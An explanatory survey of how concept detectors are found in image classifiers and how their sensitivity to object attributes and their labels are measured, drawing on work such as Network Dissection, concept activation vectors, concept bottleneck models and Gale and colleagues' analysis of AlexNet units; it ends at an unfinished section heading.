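# How concept detectors in image classifiers respond to changes in object attributes

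## What is a concept detector, and what does it mean for it to be sensitive to an attribute?

A concept detector is a signal inside an image classifier that rises when the picture contains something a person could name, such as a wheel, a dog, a patch of stripes or a bird's yellow crown. The inside of a classifier is a very large set of numbers, and named signals give researchers some way to describe what the network responds to. Cars vary in colour, size and shape, and a signal that rises for cars may rise further for red ones than for grey ones. The detector's sensitivity to an attribute, such as colour, is how much the signal changes when that attribute changes and the rest of the picture stays the same.

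For example, a detector labelled "car" might be given three photographs: a red car on a road, the same car repainted grey, and the same road with no car.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. Much of the work on concept detectors uses convolutional networks, and AlexNet, from 2012, is the simplest of the famous ones. As Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, AlexNet passes an image of 224 by 224 pixels through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each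 category of object or animal in the ImageNet photo collection. A final step turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 of them, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, and adds the results to get a single number. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, shows how well each patch matched the filter. Each filter and its map make up one channel of the layer, so the layer's activations form a block of C × H × W numbers, where C is the number of channels and H and W are the height and width of each map in cells.

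If one channel responds to wheels, its map for the red car has high values where the wheels are and low values elsewhere. To get one number for the whole picture, a researcher has to pool the map by taking its largest value or by adding up (or averaging) all the cells. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes* that the largest value stays the same when an object moves or changes size. A sum changes when a car is nearer, because the car fills more cells. Some of a detector's apparent sensitivity to size can therefore come from the pooling rather than from the network.

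The receptive field of a cell in a feature map is the part of the image that can affect that cell, and it grows from layer to layer. A cell in AlexNet's first layer depends on 11 by 11 pixels. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells are four pixels apart, so a later cell that takes in a 5 by 5 block of these cells depends on 27 by 27 pixels (four steps of four, plus eleven). Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) extended this calculation to whole networks in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. For the last feature map, they got a receptive field 195 pixels wide in an AlexNet variant and 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50, a deeper network. The ResNet-50 field is wider than the images such networks usually take in. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than those at the edge, but the architecture still allows a car detector in a late layer of ResNet-50 to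 respond to the road, verge and sky as well as the car, because they are all within its receptive field.

### Concepts, attributes and the forms a detector takes

A concept is any visual property or thing that a person can name. It can be as simple as "striped" or as complicated as "car", and it needs no definition in words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by a set of example images, so "curly" is whatever a collection of curly hairstyles and curly textures has in common. Anyone with a search engine can collect images to define a concept this way, but the concept will also include anything else the images share.

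An attribute is a property that can vary while the object stays the same kind of thing, such as colour, texture, material, the shape of a part, size, position or viewpoint. *Visual Genome* (2016), a large collection of photographs with detailed labels, also includes pose ("bent"), state ("transparent") and emotion. Its labels attach each attribute to one object rather than to the whole image. Tests of sensitivity need the same distinction. If a photograph shows a grey car in front of a red barn, a test of sensitivity to the car's colour must change the colour of the car without changing the barn.

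The same property can be an attribute in one test and a concept in another. Yellow is an attribute of a bird's crown, but "yellow crown" is also a concept that a person can name and a network can have a detector for.

Detectors come in three forms. The simplest is a single neuron, which in a convolutional layer usually means a whole channel, because the layer applies the same filter at every position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a car neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. It responds most when there are wheels at the bottom of the part of the image it covers and car windows at the top, as in a side view of a car.

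A detector can also be a direction in activation space. Write a layer's activations for one image as a list of numbers **z**, and take a second list **v** of the same length as weights. The detector's response is the weighted sum **v** · **z**. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Kim and colleagues get their weights by training a small linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of concept images from those of random images. They call the resulting direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. One reason to use directions is that a layer may have no single neuron for a concept. In the next layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found no neuron that cleanly detects cars; the network spreads its car signal over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts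 of cars and cat legs. It would be hard to detect cars in that layer with one neuron, but a weighted sum over many neurons might still pick them out.

In the remaining form, the detector is an output trained to predict a named concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) resizes one layer of a network to have one neuron for each concept on a list, and trains each neuron to predict its concept. The network then predicts the class from those outputs alone. The paper's bird model has 112 such outputs, for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to pick one of 200 species. Its knee x-ray model does the same with ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The concepts in these models are chosen before training, which is meant to make each output match its concept, whereas a neuron or direction is named only after the network has been trained.

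### Three quantities that share one name

The literature uses "sensitivity" for at least three different measurements, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. In an invented example, the car detector gives 8 for the red car, 6 for the grey car and 1 for the empty road.

**Attribute sensitivity** is the change in the detector's response when one attribute in the image changes. Here repainting the car changes the response by 2. If the response had stayed the same, the detector would be invariant to colour, at least for this car and this pair of colours. The comparison works only because everything else stayed fixed. If the grey car had been a different model in a car park, we couldn't tell whether the change of 2 came from the colour, the bodywork or the car park.

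**Selectivity** is how much more strongly the detector responds to images with its concept than to images without it. The two cars average 7 and the road gets 1, so this detector separates images with cars from images without them rather well. Recall is the share of images containing the concept that the detector flags. The word "sensitivity" usually refers to recall, since it is the standard term for it in signal detection and medical testing. If the detector flags everything above 7, it flags the red car and misses the grey one, for a recall of one half. A detector can have a high average response to its concept and still miss many images that contain it. Gale and colleagues found that the units in AlexNet that scored as most selective had poor hit rates, many false alarms, or both.

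To measure **class sensitivity**, the researcher leaves the picture of the red car unchanged, adds a small amount of the car vector to its activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the score for a class such as "sports car" goes up or down. Kim and colleagues call this "conceptual sensitivity", and their standard example is how much the zebra score depends on stripes. It measures how the later layers use a direction, but not what in an image produces activations along that direction.

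Whether a detector is selective for a concept, whether it is sensitive to an attribute, and whether the network uses it are separate questions. A detector could give 7 for every car, whatever its colour, and 1 for every empty road. It would then be selective for cars and invariant to colour, but the later layers might still ignore it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. Attribute sensitivity concerns a third question, which is what in the image affects the detector's output. Repainting the car and recording the change in the class score, without using a detector, measures how much the prediction relies on colour.

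### When a detector should change and when it should not

Whether a detector should be sensitive to an attribute depends on its concept. A detector for crown colour must change its output when the crown goes from blue to yellow, but a detector for "bird" should give the same output for both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues state the second requirement formally. Let p(x) be 1 if the concept is present in image x and 0 if it is absent, and let T be some change to the image. If p(T(x)) = p(x), the change has not affected whether the concept is present, and ideally the detector should not react. Flipping a photograph left to right does not make a car appear or vanish, so a car detector should be invariant to flipping. It should also be invariant to repainting the car, but a "red car" detector should not be.

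Many detectors are invariant to some attributes and sensitive to others, so calling a detector "robust" or "sensitive" means little without naming the attribute. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two units from one layer of the image classifier VGG-19. One responds to a dark grid on a lighter background. Rotating or shifting the grid doesn't affect its response, but changing the spacing or colour of the lines does. The other responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The shape's colour and size can vary, but not its position.

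Missing sensitivity can be as much of a problem as unwanted sensitivity. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bird that does not exist. A concept bottleneck model still labelled the crown blue, and its whole list of concepts was exactly the list for an ordinary blue jay. The training labels may be part of the reason. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. A network trained on such labels can get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its standard list of concepts, without using the crown at all. Koh and colleagues report a concept error of about 3% on new photographs, but these showed the same 200 species, so a network could score equally well by detecting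 each attribute or by recognising the species. The labels are probably not the whole explanation, because Bader and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in models whose concept labels came from individual images.

Unwanted sensitivity is the opposite case, and it can extend to things that are not attributes of the object. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives the example of a teddy-bear detector that scores higher when the bear is in an educational setting. The test compares the detector's scores for teddy bears in such settings with its scores for teddy bears elsewhere. Every image contains a teddy bear, so any consistent gap in the scores must come from something other than the bear's presence.

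Whether a sensitivity is unwanted depends on the detector's name as well as on the network. Kim and colleagues found that the colour red matters to the class "fire engine", as expected for a network trained to sort photographs, since red helps identify most fire engines. If an internal signal rises for red, boxy vehicles and someone labels it "fire engine", the fault is in the label rather than the network, because the signal detects something less specific than the label implies. It is more reasonable to blame the model when it is a concept bottleneck model, because it was trained to detect the named concept.

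Measuring a detector's sensitivity to attributes also matters in practice, because people who use a detector to explain a prediction or check a medical model generally assume that its name describes what it detects. Nicolson and colleagues note that a vector labelled "striped" might encode "striped" and "red" together, which they call entanglement, and that users can't tell this from the label alone. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The two detectors respond similarly to ordinary photographs because the texture and the object nearly always appear together.

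High accuracy does not show that a probe detects its intended concept, either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object. They then trained a second set whose positive examples were images without the object that the original probes had flagged by mistake. The original probes distinguished images with the object from images without it 81% of the time, and the second set did so 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The original probe for "car" appears to respond to vegetation and stretches of road as well as to cars. Such a probe could do well on a test set of street scenes and still give an empty road a high score.

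## How are concept detectors found in an image classifier?

Nearly every method for finding a concept detector depends on labelled images. Some researchers search the network's existing channels for one that matches a label. Others use the labelled images to compute a new direction in activation space. Still others use the labels to train the network itself, as in concept bottleneck models.

### Naming a single channel

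In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues name a channel by comparing the places where it is active with the places where people have marked a concept. This requires images with labelled regions, so they merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply only to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

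The procedure involves no training. The researchers run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's feature map each time. They then set a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed, counting all images and all positions. Because the map is coarser than the image, they enlarge it by interpolation, and they mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives a mask of where the channel is strongly active, which they compare with the labelled mask for each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

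IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one of the masks)

They add up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing. A channel is considered a detector if its highest score is above 0.04, and it is named after the concept with that score.

Suppose the dataset has three tiny images and the concept is "wheel". In the first image, the wheels cover 12 pixels, the channel's mask covers 8, and 5 pixels are in both, so the union is 12 + 8 − 5 = 15. In the second, the wheels cover 20 pixels but the channel never reaches its threshold, so the image adds 20 to the union and nothing to the intersection. The third image has no wheels, but the channel marks 5 pixels of a round table, which adds 5 to the union. The score is 5/40, or 0.125, which is well above the cutoff even though the channel missed one set of wheels and marked a table.

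The cut-off of 0.04 is low, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But a much higher cut-off would make large concepts harder to detect. A channel can mark only 0.5% of all positions, so if a concept covers a tenth of the pixels, the IoU can't go above 0.05 even when every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

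The activation threshold also means that a channel's name describes only its strongest responses. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that the best single channels for "dog" and "train" each had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation in the map exceeded the threshold. This matters for tests of attribute sensitivity because repainting an object might lower a channel's response from very strong to moderate, and Network Dissection does not show what moderate responses mean.

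In AlexNet, Network Dissection mostly finds colours and textures in the first two layers and more objects and parts in the fifth. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names, using the image patches that activated each channel most. People could interpret 194 of the 256 fifth-layer channels. For those channels, the raters accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the names that other people had written. A channel can only get a name that is in Broden, and according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

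### Combining channels

A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to name, which suggests that some concepts need several channels at once. Fong and Vedaldi therefore give every channel in the layer a weight and predict a mask from all of them together:

M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ] )

Here [Aₖ > Tₖ] is 1 wherever channel k exceeds its threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights are the same at every position, so the calculation is a 1 × 1 convolution, a filter that covers all the channels but only one cell of the map at a time. Fong and Vedaldi adjust the weights by gradient descent until M matches the labelled masks.

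Among the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels, a combination of AlexNet channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of them in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. Most exceptions were concepts with very few training images or objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. In the fifth layer, masks were most accurate with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, even though colour is about the simplest kind of concept in Broden.

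Channels also serve several concepts. One in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

Since each concept has a list of weights, researchers can add and subtract concepts. When Fong and Vedaldi subtracted "green" from "grass", the nearest concepts to the result were "earth", "path" and "brown". This suggests that the grass detector has a colour component and might respond more weakly to a lawn in a dry summer. However, the matches were loose, with cosine similarities of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so I would treat this as a hint.

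### Linear probes and their weight vectors

Pixel masks take a lot of work to make. A linear probe needs only images with the concept and images without it, and Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 concept images. The probe is usually a logistic regression on one layer's activations **z**, which gives the probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(**v** · **z** + b)

Training adjusts the weights **v** and the offset b to make this loss as small as possible:

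L = − mean over positives of log p − mean over negatives of log(1 − p)

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to an image that has the concept, and the second is large when it gives a high probability to an image that doesn't. The activations for which p is one half form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector **v**, called the concept vector, is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the side with the concept. Researchers normally scale it to length 1 because only its direction matters.

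The negative images help define the concept. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that point in similar directions. A probe for brown hair can distinguish it from random photographs just by detecting hair. To isolate one property, Kim and colleagues train the probe against close alternatives, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones.

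Even well-chosen images may not determine which vector is right. A late layer of ResNet-50 produces about 100,000 numbers per image, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each of their 148 probes on 100 images. Every probe separated its training images perfectly. With so many more weights than images, a large number of boundaries separate the images equally well, and which one a probe learns depends partly on the optimisation algorithm. Two probes with perfect training scores could therefore respond differently to the same image of a repainted car.

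### Other recipes for a concept vector

The simplest alternative takes the average activations of the images with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it:

**v** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this vector a Pattern-CAV. They derive it by predicting each activation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. With yes-or-no labels, the best-fitting slopes are proportional to the difference between the means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the vector as a detector by setting the threshold halfway between its responses to the two means.

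If masks are available, they can also train a vector to respond in the right place. At each position (h, w) they add up the contributions of all the channels:

φ(h, w) = Σ_c v(c, h, w) · z(c, h, w)

They then train **v** so that σ(φ) matches the concept's mask, and call the result a Segmentation-CAV. The method resembles Net2Vec but uses the raw activations instead of a binary value for each channel. The extra labels change what the detector responds to. For "car", the ordinary probe responds mostly to wheels and road, while the mask-trained vector responds mostly to shiny metal.

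All these vectors can have a separate weight for every channel at every position, so a wheel on the left of the picture may count for more than the same wheel on the right. The ordinary probe for "building" gave a lot of weight to the upper left corner of the image, possibly because sky there is a sign of an outdoor photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues prevent this by allowing only one weight α_c per channel. The response then simplifies to

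**v** · **z** = Σ_c α_c s_c, where s_c is the sum of channel c over all positions.

Shifting the values within a map leaves s_c unchanged, so the detector's output does not depend on position. Ignoring position also cuts the number of weights from about 100,000 to about 2,000, and it suits a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position.

The table gives the average accuracy of each recipe in telling images with an object from images without it, where guessing would score 50%.

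| Recipe | Labels needed | Separate weight for each position | One weight per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Whole image | 83% | 85% |
| Difference of means | Whole image | 80% | 82% |
| Mask-trained | Pixel masks | 63% | 73% |

Using fewer weights improved all three. The mask-trained vectors rank last here, but they lose the least accuracy when random backgrounds replace the original ones.

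### Reading a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept from a layer's activations often differs from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose, in an invented layer with two channels, that a car adds α to the first channel and sunlight adds β to both, so the activations are (α + β, β). Subtracting the second channel from the first gives exactly α regardless of the sunlight, so (1, −1) is the best set of weights for detecting the car. But adding a car changes only the first channel, so it moves the activations along (1, 0).

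In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) call (1, −1) the decoding direction and (1, 0) the encoding direction. In general, they write the activations as **z** = α**s** + β**d**, where **s** is the encoding direction and **d** is a distractor, meaning anything unrelated to the concept. The decoding direction **w** must satisfy **w** · **s** = 1 and **w** · **d** = 0, so that the distractor cancels out. The two directions coincide only if **d** is perpendicular to **s**.

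Confusing the two vectors leads to errors in measuring both kinds of sensitivity. If (1, 0) is used as a detector, its response rises by 2 when the sunlight increases by 2, although the car is the same. That would look like attribute sensitivity in the network, but it comes from the choice of vector. The opposite mistake is to add (1, −1) to the activations to test how a class score reacts to "more car". This adds two units of car but also removes one unit of sunlight, so the score may be reacting to the change in sunlight.

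To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images themselves, so that they would know each concept's true encoding direction. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened x-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. The difference in activations between two versions of an image gives the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear probe, but the probe was better at telling images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend probes for detecting a concept and the difference of means for changing it.

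The difference of means is also sensitive to imbalances between the two sets of images. In the two-channel example, it gives (1, 0) only if sunlight is equally common in both sets. If the cars are on average in sunnier scenes, the vector tilts towards sunlight, and adding more images with the same imbalance won't correct it. The choice between the two methods may not matter much for ordinary concepts, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that they gave surprisingly similar vectors in ResNet-50.

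Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together, without concept labels. They train a set of linear detectors to sort image patches into groups, with penalties that push each patch into only a few groups. For each detector they then estimate the encoding direction from how the activations vary with the detector's output:

**ŝ** = cov(**z**, **w** · **z**) / var(**w** · **z**)

The estimate for each concept uses only patches that its detector flags. Using all patches would make the estimate for "car" partly represent "not tree", because a patch that shows a car doesn't show a tree, so the "car" signal is correlated with the absence of the "tree" signal. A further penalty keeps each decoding direction at right angles to the encoding directions of the other concepts. Finally, Network Dissection names the concepts.

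On synthetic data with three known concepts, the method recovered the true encoding directions. In real networks these directions are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered the pixels of an image to raise a detector's output and measured the change in activations. In two networks, about 90% of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that change. This shows that the paired directions belong together, but a well-matched pair can still be labeled with the wrong concept.

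### Training a network to output concepts

A concept bottleneck model doesn't require a search for detectors. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the model's two parts, the concept predictor g and the class predictor f.

In independent training, g learns to predict the labelled concepts and f learns to predict the class from the true labels. The two meet only when the model is in use, and f then has to work with predictions that contain errors it never saw in training. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined loss:

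L = L_class + λ Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ

A large λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right, and with λ close to 0 the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

The joint model misclassified 20% of photographs of the 200 bird species, compared with 24% for the other two bottleneck models and 17.5% for a standard network. Linear probes on the standard network got 9% of the concepts wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models. Training a network on the concepts therefore makes them easier to read from it.

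Joint training gives better class accuracy, but its concept outputs may contain information about more than the concepts. The class loss also affects these outputs, and each one is a number on a continuous scale, so it can hold more information than a yes or no. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tests this with models that have only one concept in the bottleneck. The joint model predicted the target better than the true value of that concept would allow, so its concept output must have contained other information about the target. The independent and sequential models did about as well as a predictor that had the true concept. In a jointly trained bird model, the output for "yellow crown" could therefore change for reasons unrelated to the crown.

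### Single neurons or directions

Researchers disagree about whether to study single neurons or directions across many neurons. The choice affects how to interpret a measurement of attribute sensitivity. A neuron's weights come from training the network, so a change in its response reflects the network alone, while a change along a direction found by a probe also depends on the images used to train the probe.

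The best-known evidence that concepts align with individual neurons is an experiment by Bau and colleagues on the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the channels with 256 mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network loses no information and can make the same predictions. Network Dissection found 80% fewer nameable concepts after the rotation. It should have found about as many as before if these concepts lay in all directions equally.

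This shows that channels are easier to name than random mixtures, but the mixtures in Net2Vec are not random and usually beat the best channel. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared all three kinds of unit in a ResNet-18 with 512 channels. They found that 414 channels passed the Network Dissection test, covering 204 different concepts. Of 512 learned directions, 407 passed, covering 269 concepts. Only 180 directions from principal component analysis, which looks only for the largest variation in the activations, passed, and they covered 63 concepts. Learned directions therefore had fewer duplicates than channels, but did not produce more detectors. The comparison may slightly favour the learned directions, since they were fitted to Broden images and then scored on Broden.

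Superposition is a common explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to store more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts would interfere with each other somewhat. If this is right, single neurons will often respond to a mixture of concepts, and researchers need a way to separate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. Each direction is a candidate concept detector, and researchers still have to label it.

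In 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons, mostly on evidence from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Researchers disagree about how widely this holds. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, for each word or word fragment.

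The strongest claim about image classifiers comes from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata co-wrote the work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for it. According to the essay, flaws in InceptionV1's architecture overloaded its later layers, and weak tools for examining neurons made the result look worse than it was. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are when the architecture includes later improvements and the model size and training data stay the same.

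Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for other image classifiers, researchers could measure the attribute sensitivity of neurons in newer networks without first training an autoencoder or a probe. The late neurons of InceptionV1 would be no easier to name, and a neuron that is easy to interpret may still respond differently to a red car and a grey one.

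## Does a detector respond to the object it is named after?

A detector's name can be wrong because the detector fails to respond to some images that show the object, or because it responds to images that don't. A test that checks for only one of these errors can make a detector look much better than it is.

Gale and colleagues showed in 2020 how large the difference can be. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, so a weak response can't mean that the network misclassified the picture. They recorded 5,210 units from AlexNet's last three hidden layers and scored each one with several measures that other researchers had used separately.

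### One unit at two thresholds

Unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer (fc6.1199) looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs. It easily meets a criterion that Gale and colleagues took from earlier work, under which a unit counts as an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same kind of object. But those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset.

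To count both kinds of error, choose a threshold and say that the unit flags every image above it. Then:

- precision = Monarchs flagged / all images flagged
- recall = Monarchs flagged / all Monarchs
- specificity = other images not flagged / all other images
- informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags images at random. (Flagging a random 30% of images gives a recall of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.) For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched for the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. For unit fc6.1199, the class was Monarchs and the informedness was 0.82.

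The table compares this threshold with the one that admits only the top 60 images. Gale and colleagues do not report the recall and specificity that the 0.82 is based on, so the right-hand column uses the highest recall consistent with their other results.

| Measure for fc6.1199 | Top-60 threshold | Threshold with the highest informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 60 | about 89,000 |
| Monarchs flagged | 59 | about 1,170 |
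| Precision | 98% | 1.3% |
| Recall | 5% | 94% |
| Specificity | over 99.99% | 88% |
| Informedness | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The unit's responses to Monarchs cover its whole range, from 0 to 95, with an average of 39. 72 of the Monarchs (5.8%) produce no activation, though a person can still recognise the butterfly in the example that Gale and colleagues print. Something other than the presence of a Monarch must therefore affect the response. It could be the butterfly's size, its pose or the flower it sits on, but ordinary photographs differ in all of these at once, so they can't show which one matters.

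### False alarms when the class is rare

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activate the unit above its best threshold do not show Monarchs. This share is high mostly because Monarchs are rare, making up 1,241 of the 721,536 images, or 0.17%.

The published figures are enough to check the claim. Since 72 Monarchs have zero activation, no threshold above zero can give a recall higher than 0.942. With an informedness of 0.82, that recall implies a specificity of 0.878. The unit then flags

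0.942 × 1,241 ≈ 1,170 Monarchs and

0.122 × 720,295 ≈ 87,900 other images,

so about 98.7% of the flagged images are false alarms. If the recall were lower, the same informedness would imply a smaller share, so 98.7% is the highest value consistent with these figures. The best-scoring unit in the study also responds to Monarchs, with an informedness of 0.91, and Gale and colleagues again give a false-alarm share above 99%. The same calculation puts it at 98.1% or less, even if the unit flagged every Monarch.

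The small gap between 98.7% and 99% matters less than the fact that even a very good detector would do badly on this measure. If a detector had 99% recall and 99% specificity, 85% of the images it flagged would still be false alarms. To keep false alarms below half of flagged images at 94% recall, a unit would need a specificity above 99.8%. But on a test set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, fc6.1199 would have a precision of about 89% at the same threshold.

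The term "false alarm rate" causes some of the confusion. Gale and colleagues define it as the share of other images that lie above the threshold, which is about 12% here. Their 99% figure is instead a share of the flagged images.

This objection does not apply to the low recall, which does not depend on how common Monarchs are. At the strict threshold, the unit misses 95% of Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also measured how much of a class each unit could flag before it flagged any image from another class. The best result in the network was 8%, for another unit that responds most strongly to Monarchs. They suggest that a unit might reasonably count as an object detector if, at some threshold, it flags more than half of the class and most of the images it flags belong to that class. At each of the two thresholds in the table, fc6.1199 meets only one of these conditions.

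The unit is still selective. Monarchs are nearly eight times as common among the images it flags at the lower threshold as in the whole dataset, and 60 images chosen at random would usually include none. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which fits all of these numbers.

### Averages can hide the errors

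Another common measure compares average activations. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses the index

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for class A and μ_other is its mean for everything else. For fc6.1199 the index is 0.92. The mean for Monarchs is 39, so the mean for the other images must be about 1.6. Almost 600,000 images give exactly zero, and they pull the average down so far that the other images that do activate the unit, more than 100,000 of them, hardly affect the score.

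High values of this index are common. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested score above 0.9, but only 14 have a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images. A unit can also score equally high for two classes. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), describes a unit that scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images is the orangutan, at 14%.

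Detectors named by Network Dissection can have similar problems. Gale and colleagues looked up the channel with the best Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three newer networks. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, that channel's mean activation is 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, yet none of the 60 images that activate it most come from a bus class. For the best of the three channels, in a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, 53% do. The comparison is a little unfair because Network Dissection uses labels for individual pixels, while ImageNet gives each photograph a single class. A street scene with a bus in the background may therefore count as a false alarm.

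### Which measures notice a wrong label

Because so many measures give different results, it helps to test them, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did for 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started from a neuron with a good label and a list of the images that contain the labelled concept. In one test they deleted a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other they added random images until the list was twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

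Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates for the dogs and the cat. If a researcher labels it "animal" and checks only the images that activate it, the label gets a perfect score, because all three are animals. This is how researchers often check names, by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits. Recall has the opposite weakness. The label "dog" gets a perfect recall because the neuron activates for both dogs. Intersection over union gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

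Only five measures passed both tests: intersection over union, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. For fc6.1199, it is 0.09 at the top-60 threshold and 0.03 at the other threshold.

Most of the failures involved rare concepts. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, failed for this reason, and informedness is the same measure on a different scale. Suppose 2,000 of a million photographs show dogs, half of them poodles, and a unit labeled "poodle" flags all the dogs and nothing else. Recall is 1 and specificity is 0.999, so informedness is almost perfect, although half of the flagged images show other dogs. The informedness of a label like "Monarch butterfly" therefore tends to be too high.

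Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Intersection over union and F1 scored 0.81, and checking only the images that activated a neuron most scored 0.67.

### Labels from concept induction

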